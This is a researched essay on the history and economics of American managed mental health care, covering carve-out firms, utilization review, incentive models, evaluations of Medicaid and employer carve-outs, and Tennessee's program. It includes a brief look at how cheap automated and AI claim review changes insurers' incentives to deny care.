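# Managed Mental Health Care as a Precedent for Cost-Driven AI

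## How American insurers came to manage mental health care

In American managed mental health care, an insurer, or a specialist firm working for an insurer or employer, decides which therapists and hospitals patients may use and which treatments the plan will pay for. The practice spread in the late 1980s and the 1990s, as employers and state governments looked for someone to limit spending that they thought was growing out of control. Its history bears on what happens to patients, and what restrains payers, when those who pay for care gain by spending less and acquire a new tool for doing so.

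In the 1990s insurers managed mental health care mostly through clinicians who worked by telephone from written criteria, but they increasingly use software. Goldsmith, in *Managed Care History Part III*, a 2024 essay hostile to the large insurers, estimates that UnitedHealth Group came to run about a third of all US medical claims through automated systems. Developers also now offer chatbots that do part of a therapist's work. Managed care itself replaced an arrangement in which psychiatric hospitals earned more for every day they kept a patient, and some kept patients who did not need to be there.

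### Who pays, and on what terms

Most insured Americans get their coverage through an employer. Medicare, a federal program, covers people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund jointly, covers people with low incomes. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover people in Medicare. Goldsmith counts 34.6 million people in such plans in late 2024.

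Public money pays for a larger share of mental health treatment than of health care as a whole. *Behavioral Health Spending and Use Accounts, 1986–2014* (2016), from the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), put spending on mental health treatment at $186 billion in 2014. Private insurance paid 28 percent of that, Medicaid 25 percent, Medicare 15 percent and patients 10 percent, with most of the rest coming from state and local governments. Public payers together paid 59 percent, compared with 49 percent for health care as a whole.

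Who regulates a plan depends on who bears the cost of its claims. State insurance departments license insurers, and state legislatures can require them to cover certain care. But many large employers are self-insured, meaning they pay claims from their own money and hire an insurer only to run the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) largely exempts those plans from state insurance law and puts them under the US Department of Labor. The federal government runs Medicare and sets conditions for Medicaid, which the states administer.

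The way clinicians are paid can encourage them to provide more care or less. Under fee-for-service, the payer pays for each service delivered. A therapist who charges $100 a session and sees a patient twenty times bills $2,000, and a twenty-first session brings in another $100. Under capitation, the payer pays a fixed sum per enrolled person, however much care that person uses. A clinic that gets $5 a month for each of 10,000 members receives $600,000 for the year, and a twenty-first session adds to its costs but not to its income.

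A carve-out is a separate contract under which a specialist firm manages only the mental health and addiction benefits. An employee might deal with one company for a broken leg and another for depression. Either the employer or the general health insurer signs the contract with the specialist firm. If the insurer signs it, the employee may never hear of it.

Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is necessary and whether the plan will pay for it. Insurers call it prior authorization when a hospital must get approval before admitting a patient. A reviewer may also check during the stay whether the patient still needs to be in the hospital, or examine the records after discharge. The standard in each case is medical necessity, the contractual test that care must meet before the plan covers it. A plan might cover a hospital stay for a suicidal patient but not for someone who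 would do as well in a day program. Parity is the legal requirement that limits on mental health coverage be no stricter than those on other medical coverage. Under parity, a plan that pays for unlimited visits to a cardiologist cannot stop paying for psychotherapy after twenty visits.

### Strict limits and full hospitals

Insurers restricted coverage of mental health care long before managed mental health care began. *Organizing and Financing Mental Health Services*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1999 report on mental health, attributes the restrictions to insurers' fear of paying for years of intensive psychotherapy and for long, largely custodial hospital stays. Some insurers refused to cover mental illness at all. Others set lower annual and lifetime limits for mental illness than for physical illness, and charged higher deductibles and copayments. A patient might owe half the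 price of each therapy session.

Insurers set these limits because they worried about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to use care they would not value at its full price, and adverse selection, the tendency of the most generous plan to attract the people who will cost it most. They also knew that state mental hospitals would take patients whose benefits ran out. The Institute of Medicine's *Managing Managed Care* (1997) describes the public system as, in effect, catastrophic insurance, which let private purchasers limit coverage strictly while employees still had somewhere to go for care. The limits saved money but did not distinguish between patients by need. A 50 percent copayment discourages the patient who badly needs therapy as well as the one who could do without it, and a lifetime ceiling cuts off coverage for the sickest patients.

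The limits also failed to keep hospital spending down. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined the federal programs Medicare, Medicaid and CHAMPUS, the last of which covered military families. GAO (1993) found that their combined costs for inpatient psychiatric care had risen 83 percent, from $2.9 billion in 1986 to $5.3 billion in 1991. The market had also attracted investors. GAO's *Juvenile Justice* (1994) counted 184 private psychiatric hospitals in 1980 and 520 in 1990. Much of the new business came from treating children and teenagers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Psychiatric services for children grow* (1987) reported that Charter Medical, the largest for-profit chain, had gone from 11 hospitals with children's psychiatric programs in 1980 to 58.

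How payers reimbursed these hospitals helps explain the growth. Medicare paid general hospitals a fixed sum per patient based on diagnosis, so they earned nothing extra for a longer stay. Psychiatric hospitals were mostly exempt from that rule. Medicare reimbursed their costs, CHAMPUS paid them by the day, and private insurers often paid whatever they billed. At four private psychiatric hospitals that GAO examined, private insurers allowed an average of $839 a day, compared with $505 from CHAMPUS and $480 from Medicare. The most profitable patients to admit were those with private insurance and unused benefits.

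The scandal broke in Texas. In April 1991 two security officers took a 14-year-old boy from his grandparents' home to a for-profit psychiatric hospital, on the orders of a psychiatrist who had never seen him and had falsified his credentials. The hospital waited until the fourth day to test the boy for drugs, and the test was negative. It took a state senator and a court order to get him out. In state senate hearings that year, about 175 witnesses testified for some 80 hours. They alleged that hospitals had paid bounties for patients, billed for services they never provided, held voluntary patients without medical reason, and discharged people, whatever their condition, once the insurance ran out. Holding patients too long and discharging them too early are opposite clinical failings, but both can result from keeping patients for as long as their insurance pays.

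The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported similar complaints from other states, from New Jersey to California. Four hospital chains settled with the Texas attorney general for $12.8 million without admitting guilt. In June 1994 one of the largest chains, National Medical Enterprises, paid $379 million to settle a federal fraud investigation, according to press coverage quoted in the San Diego Reader.

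GAO thought the proven cases in federal programs were relatively few. Reviews of patient records are better evidence of how much hospital care was unnecessary than hearing testimony, because the witnesses were not a representative sample. After a complaint, Medicare reviewed cases at five Texas hospitals belonging to one chain. It refused to pay for some or all of the stay in 28 percent of cases at the worst hospital, in 8 to 22 percent at three others, and in none at the fifth, which had only 13 cases. Separately, a child psychiatrist working for federal inspectors read the files of 100 young Medicaid patients in Oklahoma and 100 in Louisiana. About 25 percent of those in Oklahoma and 32 percent in Louisiana either did not need inpatient care or did not meet Medicaid's requirements for it. Most cases in both reviews passed, but an honest reviewer would still have found many to refuse.

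A former president of the hospital industry's trade association and the medical director of one hospital told GAO that insurers' scrutiny, together with better medication, made a repeat of the excesses unlikely in the 1990s. In California, the average private hospital stay for minors with conduct, attention and similar disorders fell from 33 days in 1986 to 19 in 1991, but GAO would not draw a firm conclusion from the drop.

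The incentive persisted after that decade. The Salt Lake Tribune's *How a leading chain of psychiatric hospitals traps patients* (2024) made much the same accusation against Acadia Healthcare, which runs more than 50 psychiatric hospitals. Acadia replied that the cases were unrepresentative and that it bases decisions about patients on medical necessity.

### The carve-out firms and the case for them

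In the late 1980s, employers believed that mental health costs were out of control, and some reported that these costs were outpacing their other health costs by 5 to 20 percent a year. But *Spending For Mental Health And Substance Abuse Treatment, 1996* (McKusick, Mark and colleagues, 1998) estimated that, nationally, private insurers' spending on mental health and addiction grew by 8.0 percent a year from 1986 to 1996, while their spending on all care grew by 8.9 percent. The ten-year average could hide faster growth in the first few years, and much of the care was already managed by 1996. Still, the alarm may have partly reflected the experience of particular employers.

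They turned to specialist companies called carve-out firms. A carve-out firm typically recruited a network of therapists and hospitals, negotiated fees, wrote treatment protocols, ran a crisis phone line and reviewed requests for care. Large employers moved first. By 1995, 35 percent of employers with 5,000 or more workers had a carve-out contract, compared with 3 percent of those with fewer than 500. State Medicaid programs followed, with Massachusetts and Utah among the early adopters.

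*Mental Health Carve-Outs* (Grazier and Eselius, 1999) cites industry figures that put 41.2 percent of the US population under managed mental health care in 1993 and 57.1 percent at the end of 1996. By 1999 the number was almost 177 million people, or 72 percent of those with insurance, and three companies covered more than half of them. These totals include arrangements ranging from firms that only reviewed hospital admissions to firms that took a fixed payment per member and stood to lose money if patients used more care than expected.

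That difference affected how strong the motive to deny care was. In most carve-outs of the 1990s, according to Grazier and Eselius, the firm received a monthly fee for administration and bore no risk for the cost of treatment, although contracts that shifted some of the risk were becoming more common. A firm on a flat fee did not keep the money saved by refusing a hospital day, but it presumably still had to show its client some savings to get the contract renewed.

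The designers of carve-outs had a serious case that was only partly about money. They argued first that a firm managing only mental health care could hire staff with the expertise to judge whether a person with schizophrenia was ready to leave hospital, which few employees of a general insurer could do. Such a firm could also steer patients to clinicians with good records. And because it sent thousands of patients to a hospital, it could ask for a discount that no single employer would get.

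Another argument is based on adverse selection. Where employees choose among several health plans, the plan with the best mental health benefits tends to attract the people who expect to need them, and loses money as a result. Every plan therefore has a reason to offer slightly worse mental health benefits than its rivals. If the employer takes mental health out of all the plans and gives it to one firm, employees can't choose a plan for its mental health benefits, and no plan gains by deterring people who are ill.

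Case-by-case review also offered a way to replace the old limits on coverage. If a reviewer could refuse unneeded hospital days, the plan could afford to drop the limit that ended everyone's hospital coverage after thirty days, and to pay for day programs and other treatments more intensive than weekly therapy but less intensive than a hospital stay. Sponsors also had less admirable motives. Grazier and Eselius mention that an employer or state could have an outside firm exclude clinicians it did not want to be seen excluding itself, and that a carve-out could get employees used to managed care before their other benefits came under it.

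Critics raised doubts just as early. The manager of a separate mental health budget gets little credit for savings elsewhere in medicine and has an incentive to let costs fall on someone else. A firm whose members may soon change plans has little reason to pay for prevention. More people with depression see a family doctor than a specialist, so a contract that separates the two kinds of care can make it harder to treat them well. Some insurers later acted on that last objection. The trade magazine Managed Care reported in 2012 that Aetna had ended its contract with the carve-out firm Magellan in 2005 and brought the work in-house. Even so, the magazine put enrollment in carve-outs at 171 million.

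### A smaller share of health spending

People who call managed mental health care a success most often cite the fall in mental health and addiction treatment's share of US health spending, from 9.3 percent in 1986 to 7.3 percent in 2005. An article in *Managed Care* opened with this statistic as proof that the industry had slowed the growth of costs.

The numbers are correct. They come from federal estimates published in *Changes In US Spending On Mental Health And Substance Abuse Treatment, 1986–2005* (Mark, Levit and colleagues, 2011, *Health Affairs*). Mental health and substance abuse treatment accounted for $135 billion of the $1.85 trillion spent on health care in 2005, or 7.3 percent. SAMHSA has since revised the series. Its *National Expenditures for Mental Health Services & Substance Abuse Treatment 1986-2009* (2013) shows the share falling from 9.4 percent in 1986 to 7.4 percent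 in 2004. The 2016 edition, which replaces the earlier ones, gives 9.3 percent for 1986, 7.2 percent for 2005 and 7.5 percent for 2014. Every version shows a drop of about two percentage points.

Spending on mental health and addiction treatment rose by more than 6 percent a year, but spending on the rest of medicine rose faster. Addiction treatment lost proportionally more of its share of national health spending, falling from 2.0 to 1.1 percent by 2002, while mental health care fell from 7.3 to 6.3 percent by 2000. The timing is consistent with managed care as the cause, since SAMHSA places the most intensive expansion of managed mental health care between 1992 and 1998. But growth in all health spending also slowed in those years. McKusick and colleagues suggested that mental health care might respond more to cost control than other care does, or that nursing homes and other institutions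 might account for more of overall health spending. National shares cannot establish the cause, and they do not measure how patients fared. Studies that compare the same plan before and after a carve-out provide better evidence on both.

### Main events to 2026

- 1974: Congress passes ERISA, which shields many employer plans from state law.
- 1980–1990: The number of private psychiatric hospitals rises from 184 to 520.
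- 1991: The Texas senate holds hearings on abuses by psychiatric hospitals.
- 1994: National Medical Enterprises pays $379 million to settle a federal fraud investigation.
- 1996: Congress passes a first, narrow parity law, on annual and lifetime dollar limits.
- 1999: Enrollment in managed mental health care reaches almost 177 million.
- 2008: Congress passes a much broader parity law, which also covers addiction treatment.
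- 2010: The Affordable Care Act requires many insurers to cover mental health care.
- 2019: A federal judge in California rules that United Behavioral Health's coverage guidelines were too restrictive; an appeals court later overturns much of the decision.
- 2021: UnitedHealth companies settle with New York State and the US Labor Department over, among other things, an algorithm that singled out therapy patients for review.
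- 2023: Families of Medicare Advantage patients sue UnitedHealth over an algorithm that they say cut short nursing care.
- 2024: Federal agencies issue stricter parity rules, which the next administration declines to enforce in 2025.
- 2025: A California law reserves denials on grounds of medical necessity for licensed clinicians, and Illinois bars AI from providing therapy.
- 2026: Medicare begins a pilot in six states in which private firms use AI to help with prior authorization.

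## What economic theory predicts when a payer gains by spending less

When an insurer spends less on mental health care, it may be cutting treatment that patients need or treatment that does little good. Economic theory gives reasons to expect some of both. It also suggests which patients are most at risk and why the terms of an insurer's contract matter.

### Why some cuts do no harm

Suppose a therapy session costs $100 and the patient pays $10 of it. A patient who thinks the session is worth $40 will go, so the session costs more than it is worth. Economists call this moral hazard, though it involves no misconduct. If the insurer refused to pay, the patient would lose $30 of net benefit and the other people in the plan would save $90. Newhouse (1996), in *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers*, describes the trade-off. Fuller coverage protects people better against large bills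 but encourages more care that is worth less than it costs, so coverage should be less generous where use responds more to price.

Insurers had long believed that psychotherapy was such a service. The best test was the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, began in the 1970s. Researchers randomly assigned families at six sites to one of 14 insurance plans for three or five years. Some plans were free, while others charged patients up to 95 percent of each bill until they reached an annual ceiling. Because the families did not choose their plans, adverse selection could not explain the differences in use.

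*Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) found that the least generous coverage cut total health spending by 31 percent compared with free care. For outpatient psychotherapy, Manning, Wells and Ware (1986) found that people with free care spent 133 percent more than those who paid 95 percent of the fee. This response to price was large but not significantly larger than that for other outpatient care, and even free psychotherapy cost only $32 per person per year.

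*The Effects of Insurance Generosity on the Psychological Distress and Well-Being* (Wells, Manning and Valdez, 1989) found no significant harm to mental health, on average, from cost sharing. Poorer people who began in good mental health did better with it than with free care. The finding is less reassuring about people who most needed treatment. In a companion analysis, Manning, Wells and colleagues (1989) found that people who began in poor mental health responded relatively better to free care, but could not tell whether it left them better off in absolute terms. Wells, Manning and Valdez could not settle the question for people who were both sick and poor. The experiment also left out elderly and disabled people, and it capped every family's annual costs, which protected them from very large bills.

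A later randomized study in Oregon found that Medicaid coverage substantially reduced depression among low-income adults, according to The Lund Report's *Expanding Medicaid* (2013). This differs from RAND's result, but both can be right because the Oregon study compared coverage with no coverage, while RAND compared generous coverage with less generous coverage. Even the RAND economists did not recommend meager benefits. Manning, Wells and colleagues calculated that patients should pay 25 to 50 percent of the cost of outpatient care, with a ceiling of $1,000 a year and coverage for up to 52 visits.

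Charging patients is also a crude way to remove low-value care. Keeler, Wells and colleagues (1986), in *The Demand for Episodes of Mental Health Services*, found that it sharply reduced the number of courses of treatment people started but hardly changed how long they lasted, so it did little about the long treatments that worried insurers. A good reviewer could in principle let anyone start treatment, then end payment once it no longer helped. Price may also matter less than it once did. *New estimates of the demand for physical and mental health treatment* (2010), using data from 1996 to 2003, found that outpatient mental health care had become substantially less responsive to price.

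### Work that nobody measures

Whether reviewers do this well depends partly on what their employer rewards. In the standard analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which would encourage teachers to drill the basic skills on the test at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

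In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. When the employer can't observe the second task at all, the best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × k

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth $100 but takes half an hour from unmeasured work worth $200 an hour. The gain and the loss cancel out, and the best bonus is zero. The full formula also reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

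Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a case like home remodeling. A homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without that care, and the builder can shift attention freely between punctuality and care, any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's effort to it, so the best contract pays a fixed wage.

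A company managing mental health care is in a similar position. It can count hospital days and dollars every month, but it has much more trouble measuring whether a patient recovered or whether someone it turned away got worse. If it pays its reviewers mainly for savings, or an employer pays it that way, the model predicts less attention to those outcomes, even if nobody intends to harm patients. The result is also an argument for paying a carve-out firm a flat administrative fee, because such a firm has less reason to neglect outcomes its client can't see.

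### Why plans may ration mental health care hardest

A health plan can also gain by changing who its members are. Frank, Glazer and McGuire (2000) modeled competing plans that receive a fixed payment for each member. They described how tightly a plan rations each service with a "shadow price", the benefit that a dollar of care must produce before the plan will provide it. Patients aren't charged this price. At a shadow price of 1, patients get all care worth at least what it costs, and at 2 they get only care worth at least twice its cost.

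Healthcare Economist's *Measuring adverse selection in managed health care* (2006) sets out the plan's profit, which in simplified notation is

profit = sum over all potential members of n × (R − m)

Here n is the chance that a person joins, R is the payment the plan receives for that person, and m is what it spends on the person's care. If the plan rations a service more tightly, m falls, but so does n for people who want the service. Normally the risk of losing members restrains the plan. But if a plan receives $4,000 a year for each member and spends $9,000 on someone with bipolar disorder, it is $5,000 better off when that person joins a rival.

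The plan therefore puts the tightest limits on services whose users bring it the least profit. Suppose that all members are equally likely to join and equally sensitive to quality, and that average profit, weighted by use of each service, is $300 for physiotherapy and $150 for psychiatric care. In the model, a dollar of psychiatric care must then do twice as much good as a dollar of physiotherapy before the plan provides it. Managers can do this without knowing who is ill or refusing anyone, by setting a small budget for psychiatry and leaving clinicians to do their best with it. Healthcare Economist describes the opposite case, in which a plan offers free gym memberships to attract healthy people.

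*Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* explains that a service is a likely target for cuts when people can predict that they will use it and its users also tend to use a lot of other care. If people can't predict their use, they won't choose a plan for that service. Mental health care meets both conditions to some degree. Frank, McGuire and colleagues, in *Solutions for Adverse Selection in Behavioral Health Care* (1997), found that Michigan Medicaid members cost an average of $1,873, while those who used any mental health or addiction care cost $3,722. About 65 percent of the difference was for that care, and the rest was for other medicine. They also describe two Blue Cross plans for federal employees that charged patients 20 percent and 25 percent of the cost. Members of the more generous plan used two to three times as much mental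 health care, a gap far too large for the small difference in price to explain.

Laws that require generous benefits do not remove this incentive. In an example that Frank, McGuire and colleagues built from interviews with managed care firms, a plan promises up to 50 therapy visits a year, but the firm authorizes 10 and a reviewer must approve any more. A plan could also make brief counseling easy to get and intensive treatment hard, which would attract people with mild problems and deter those with severe ones. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* lists waiting times and authorizations among the tools insurers can use to do this.

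A single carve-out for all of an employer's workers removes health plans' incentive to avoid costly members, as the designers of carve-outs argued. When each plan hires its own carve-out firm instead, the arrangement is also called a carve-out, but the plans still compete to avoid those members.

### Contracts that weaken the incentive

A payer can also soften the incentive by sharing the financial risk. Most such contracts fit the formula

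payment = fixed sum + share × actual cost

Under full capitation, the payer reimburses none of the firm's actual costs, so the firm keeps every dollar it saves. If the payer reimburses 80 percent of actual costs, the firm keeps only 20 cents of each dollar saved. Frank, McGuire and colleagues report that carve-out contracts more often shared risk than used full capitation, and that several, including those of Massachusetts and Iowa Medicaid, capped both profit and loss. Suppose a firm keeps 20 percent of whatever it saves against a $6 million spending target, up to $300,000. Saving $1 million earns it $200,000, but once it has saved $1.5 million, refusing more care earns it nothing more. Risk sharing and profit caps also give the firm less reason to cut real waste.

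Quality bonuses reward something besides savings, but they protect only the care that the payer measures. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts gave medical groups a budget for their patients' care and bonuses based on 64 measures. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a systematic review, notes that most of those measures were unrelated to mental health or addiction. Groups at financial risk for mental health care provided slightly less of it, though spending on it did not change.

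Risk adjustment addresses the selection problem by paying plans more for sicker members. If the extra payment matched the extra cost, a plan would have no reason to avoid anyone. The match has been poor for mental health. In one study of about 30,000 Medicaid members in New Hampshire, described by Frank, McGuire and colleagues, the best method explained 13 percent of the variation in spending on mental health and addiction care. The Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces used a newer formula, but Harvard Medical School's *Managing the Marketplace* reports that it recognized only 20 percent of people with mental health diagnoses and underpaid plans by 16 percent for the group as a whole.

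Plans appear to respond to gaps in risk adjustment. In *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011) found that after Medicare improved its formula, private plans selected members less on the traits it included and more on those it left out. In *Screening in Contract Design*, Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2019) found that risk adjustment and reinsurance in the marketplaces removed insurers' incentive to avoid most kinds of patients. A minority of patients remained predictably unprofitable, and insurers designed coverage of the drugs those patients used in ways consistent with trying to deter them from enrolling.

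### When reviewing a claim pays

Even an insurer that keeps all its savings will not review every claim, because review costs money. Reviewing a claim pays when

d × (1 − a × r) × s > c

where d is the chance that the review ends in a denial, a is the share of denials that patients or clinicians appeal, r is the share of appeals they win, s is the saving from a denial that stands, and c is the cost of the review.

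For illustration, suppose that 10 percent of reviews end in denial, that patients appeal 1 percent of denials, and that they win 80 percent of appeals. If a nurse's review costs $60, the insurer saves money on average only by reviewing claims above about $605. If software does the review for $1, the threshold falls to about $10. The table shows the insurer's average gain or loss per review for three invented claims, both at this appeal rate and if patients appeal half of all denials.

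| Claim | $60 review, 1% appealed | $1 review, 1% appealed | $60 review, 50% appealed | $1 review, 50% appealed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Therapy session, $120 | −$48 | +$11 | −$53 | +$6 |
| Psychological testing, $800 | +$19 | +$78 | −$12 | +$47 |
| Hospital stay, $10,000 | +$932 | +$991 | +$540 | +$599 |

If each review cost $60, the insurer would check single therapy sessions only if it expected to deny at least half of those it checked. At $1 a review, checking pays even if the insurer denies only one in a hundred. Cheap review therefore leads insurers to check routine outpatient treatment as well as hospital stays, where managed care began.

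More appeals reduce the insurer's gain but do not reverse this result. Raising the appeal rate from 1 to 50 percent cuts the expected saving, before the cost of review, by about 40 percent. That makes the $60 review of psychological testing unprofitable, but with $1 reviews, the price above which a service is worth reviewing rises only from about $10 to $17. Appeals would restrain the insurer more if they also cost it money. If each appeal cost $100 to handle, the average gain from reviewing a therapy session at the 50 percent appeal rate would fall from about $6 to $1. Risk sharing lowers s, the share of savings the firm keeps. A firm that keeps 20 percent gains only $24 from denying a $120 session, so at the 1 percent appeal rate it would make about $1.40 per review.

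The formula leaves out the value of care to the patient, so it can't show whether patients lose. The insurer saves the same $120 by refusing a useless session as by refusing one that would have prevented a suicide attempt. In the example, 90 of every 100 requests end in approval, and software could give those patients an answer in seconds when a nurse might take days. Cheap review could leave patients better off if it approved good care faster and denied mostly care of little value. If it denied useful care and few patients appealed, the insurer would profit more and patients would be worse off.

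### Reputation, professional norms and competition

A firm that denies needed care may lose its clients. Frank, McGuire and colleagues report that most carve-out contracts lasted two or three years, that large ones typically drew four to ten bidders, and that Ohio and Massachusetts had replaced firms that disappointed them. The risk of losing a contract restrains a firm only if the client can see the harm and cares about it. An employer sees its costs in every report, but an employee who was refused treatment for depression may never tell the benefits office. Firms may then win contracts through a reputation for saving money rather than for providing good care.

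Clinicians also have professional standards, and many would refuse to deny care they thought a patient needed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume something similar, that people do some work well without any bonus. But these standards matter only where clinicians still have a decision to make. In the model of Frank, Glazer and McGuire, clinicians give the available care to the patients who will benefit most, but the plan still provides too little psychiatric care because managers set the budget.

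Competition for members is the weakest protection for people with serious mental illness. It works only if people can judge a plan's mental health care before they need it, they can switch plans, and the plan wants to keep them. Many employees are offered only one plan, and a plan that receives the same payment for every member may want its costliest members to leave.

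## Before-and-after studies of mental health carve-outs

Researchers usually measured a carve-out's effects by comparing a plan's spending and care before and after the switch. Suppose an employer spent $200 per worker on mental health care in the year before and $140 in the year after. Some of that $60 drop might have happened anyway. If spending at a similar employer that kept its old arrangements fell from $200 to $180 over the same period, the carve-out probably accounts for about $40 of the drop. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if spending at both employers would have changed by the same amount without the carve-out, which nobody can check directly.

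Most of the early studies had no comparison group. Of the 11 evaluations Grazier and Eselius reviewed, only the two from Utah had one, made up of patients who stayed in ordinary Medicaid. In the others, the effect of anything else that changed at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the carve-out. At one large West Coast employer, hospital admissions were already falling before the carve-out began. The carve-out also brought access to residential and day treatment, so it was hard to tell how much of the later savings came from management and how much from the new benefits.

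The timing of the switch can also make a carve-out's savings look larger than they were. IBM's mental health and addiction costs rose from about $81 million to $106 million in two years. IBM then hired a carve-out firm, and costs fell by nearly 44 percent within three years. Companies are most likely to hire such a firm after several years of high costs, and costs that have just jumped often fall again without intervention. Employers disappointed by their carve-outs also had less reason to publicize their figures.

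Most of these studies rely on insurance claims, which show whether a patient saw a therapist but not whether the patient recovered. Claims also tend to cover only one payer's spending, so a patient's move from a private hospital to a state hospital or a jail can look like a saving.

### How much the carve-outs saved

In 1993 the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health coverage for Massachusetts state employees, moved their mental health benefits to a carve-out firm. Benefits paid per employee fell by half in a year. Ma and McGuire (1998) adjusted for existing trends and estimated the reduction at 30 to 40 percent. They cautioned that their data could not establish that the carve-out was the main cause.

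Huskamp (1999), in *Episodes of Mental Health and Substance Abuse Treatment*, studied the same employees one course of treatment at a time. The cost of a course fell sharply, especially for certain severe conditions. According to the trade publisher Relias Media, the cost for depression fell 54 percent as patients moved from hospitals and other facilities to outpatient care.

Massachusetts put its Medicaid members under a carve-out in 1992. First-year costs were 22 percent below projections, even including the program's higher administrative costs. Hospital care accounted for 78 percent of the savings. The firm running the carve-out achieved the savings partly by treating more people as outpatients and partly by negotiating much lower prices with hospitals. Lower prices reduce hospitals' income but do not in themselves reduce patients' care. The number of people using mental health or addiction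 services, relative to enrollment, rose by nearly 5 percent, so the savings did not come simply from treating fewer people.

First-year results can overstate a program's savings. In Utah, three community mental health centers took over care for about half the state's Medicaid members in 1991. Total spending per member fell by an estimated 17 percent in the first year. A follow-up study that covered three and a half years and removed time trends found no significant effect on overall mental health spending.

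### Managing to the contract

Frank and McGuire (1997), in *Savings from a Medicaid carve-out for mental health and substance abuse services*, examined the finances of the Massachusetts Medicaid firm. Its spending was about 25 percent below projections adjusted for inflation. This was surprising because its contract allowed only small profits or losses from beating or missing the cost targets for treatment. The firm had a much better chance of making money by keeping its own administrative costs low.

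The firm came close to the contract's targets even where it had little to gain by reaching them. Frank and McGuire called this "managing to the contract". Massachusetts had been spending so much that savings may have come easily, but that does not explain the particular amounts saved.

Suppose a state expects to spend $200 million and writes a target of $150 million into the contract, but lets the firm keep almost none of the savings. A firm interested only in this year's profit would make little effort to reach the target. If savings were easy, spending might fall to $130 million without any effort. If spending ends up at about $150 million, the firm seems to be treating the target as an instruction.

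Pleasing the client is a plausible motive. Ma and McGuire speculated that the savings on state employees came partly from the contract itself and partly from the growth that carve-out firms could expect in a booming market. A firm that delivered what one state had asked for could show the result to the next. But if the officials who wrote the targets had a good idea of how much waste there was, a competent firm would have come close to those targets whatever its motives. One firm's record under one contract cannot rule out this explanation.

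The Group Insurance Commission deliberately limited its firm's financial risk so as not to reward skimping on care, according to *Mental health/substance abuse carve-out programs substantially reduce costs for these services*, a federal research summary. Economic theory supports that choice when the quality of care is hard to observe. Yet costs still fell by at least 30 percent. If firms manage care to meet the targets in their contracts, the purchaser's choice of cost target may matter more than the share of savings the firm keeps. A target does little harm if the firm can meet it by cutting waste and prices, but one set too low could lead the firm to refuse care that patients need, even if it earns almost nothing by doing so.

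### Therapy and medication under one carve-out

The clearest evidence that firms cut the care they pay for comes from a state Medicaid program that used a carve-out in some regions and covered mental health care together with other medical care in others. Researchers compared outpatient treatment of adults with schizophrenia in the two kinds of region between 1994 and 2000. The carve-out firm bore financial risk for therapy and rehabilitation but not for medication.

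They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50 percent chance of getting therapy means odds of 1, and a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the treatment was less common under the carve-out. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming for illustration that half of patients would have received the treatment without a carve-out.

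| Treatment | Firm at financial risk? | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | If 50% received it otherwise |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Any antipsychotic drug | No | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) | 50% |
| Newer antipsychotic, including clozapine | No | 1.05 (0.86–1.28) | 51% |
| Individual therapy | Yes | 0.27 (0.22–0.33) | 21% |
| Group therapy | Yes | 0.19 (0.14–0.25) | 16% |
| Psychosocial rehabilitation | Yes | 0.31 (0.26–0.38) | 24% |

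The differences in therapy and rehabilitation are far too large to be due to chance, while the drug results are compatible with no change. Treatments with good clinical evidence became less common, as did those with none. Incomplete records could explain part of the differences in therapy and rehabilitation, but probably not all, because a firm that receives a lump sum may log sessions less carefully than clinicians who bill for each one.

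Stable medication use is also less reassuring than it looks. *Medication Treatment Patterns for Adults With Schizophrenia in Medicaid Managed Care* (2005), a study from Colorado, points out that drugs are effectively free to the carve-out firm when someone else pays for them. The firm then has a strong incentive to encourage their use, because they can keep patients out of expensive hospital beds. A drop in medication use under such a contract is therefore a bad sign, since the most likely cause is that patients have lost contact with the clinicians who prescribe medication and help them keep taking it.

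### Tennessee's rapid switch

Tennessee is the clearest case of such a drop. On July 1, 1996, the state moved mental health care for its Medicaid members into a carve-out called TennCare Partners, which paid specialist firms a fixed sum per member. The state funded it by combining its mental health budget with money taken out of its payments to health plans. It also opened the program to people with severe mental illness who had not previously qualified for Medicaid.

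Chang and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Tennessee's Failed Managed Care Program for Mental Health and Substance Abuse Services* that the program "started chaotically and soon deteriorated into a crisis". Many patients went without care or lost touch with the people treating them. Community mental health centers kept some services going at their own expense. Relias Media reported that the head of their association told legislators that each center had put in $750,000 to $1 million, and that one in Memphis had used up its reserves and closed. In February 1997, about eight months after the launch, officials said they would return mental health care to the general health plans by the start of 1998, but they missed that deadline. Nashville Scene found the $350 million program still running two and a half years after the launch, and called it a fiasco.

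Ray, Daugherty and Meador (2003), in *Effect of a mental health "carve-out" program*, measured how the switch to a carve-out affected patients who had been taking antipsychotic drugs reliably for six months. They followed 4,507 of these patients for the year after the switch and compared them with 3,644 whose follow-up year had begun 12 months earlier. They counted a patient as having lost continuity of treatment if the patient went more than 60 days without the drugs.

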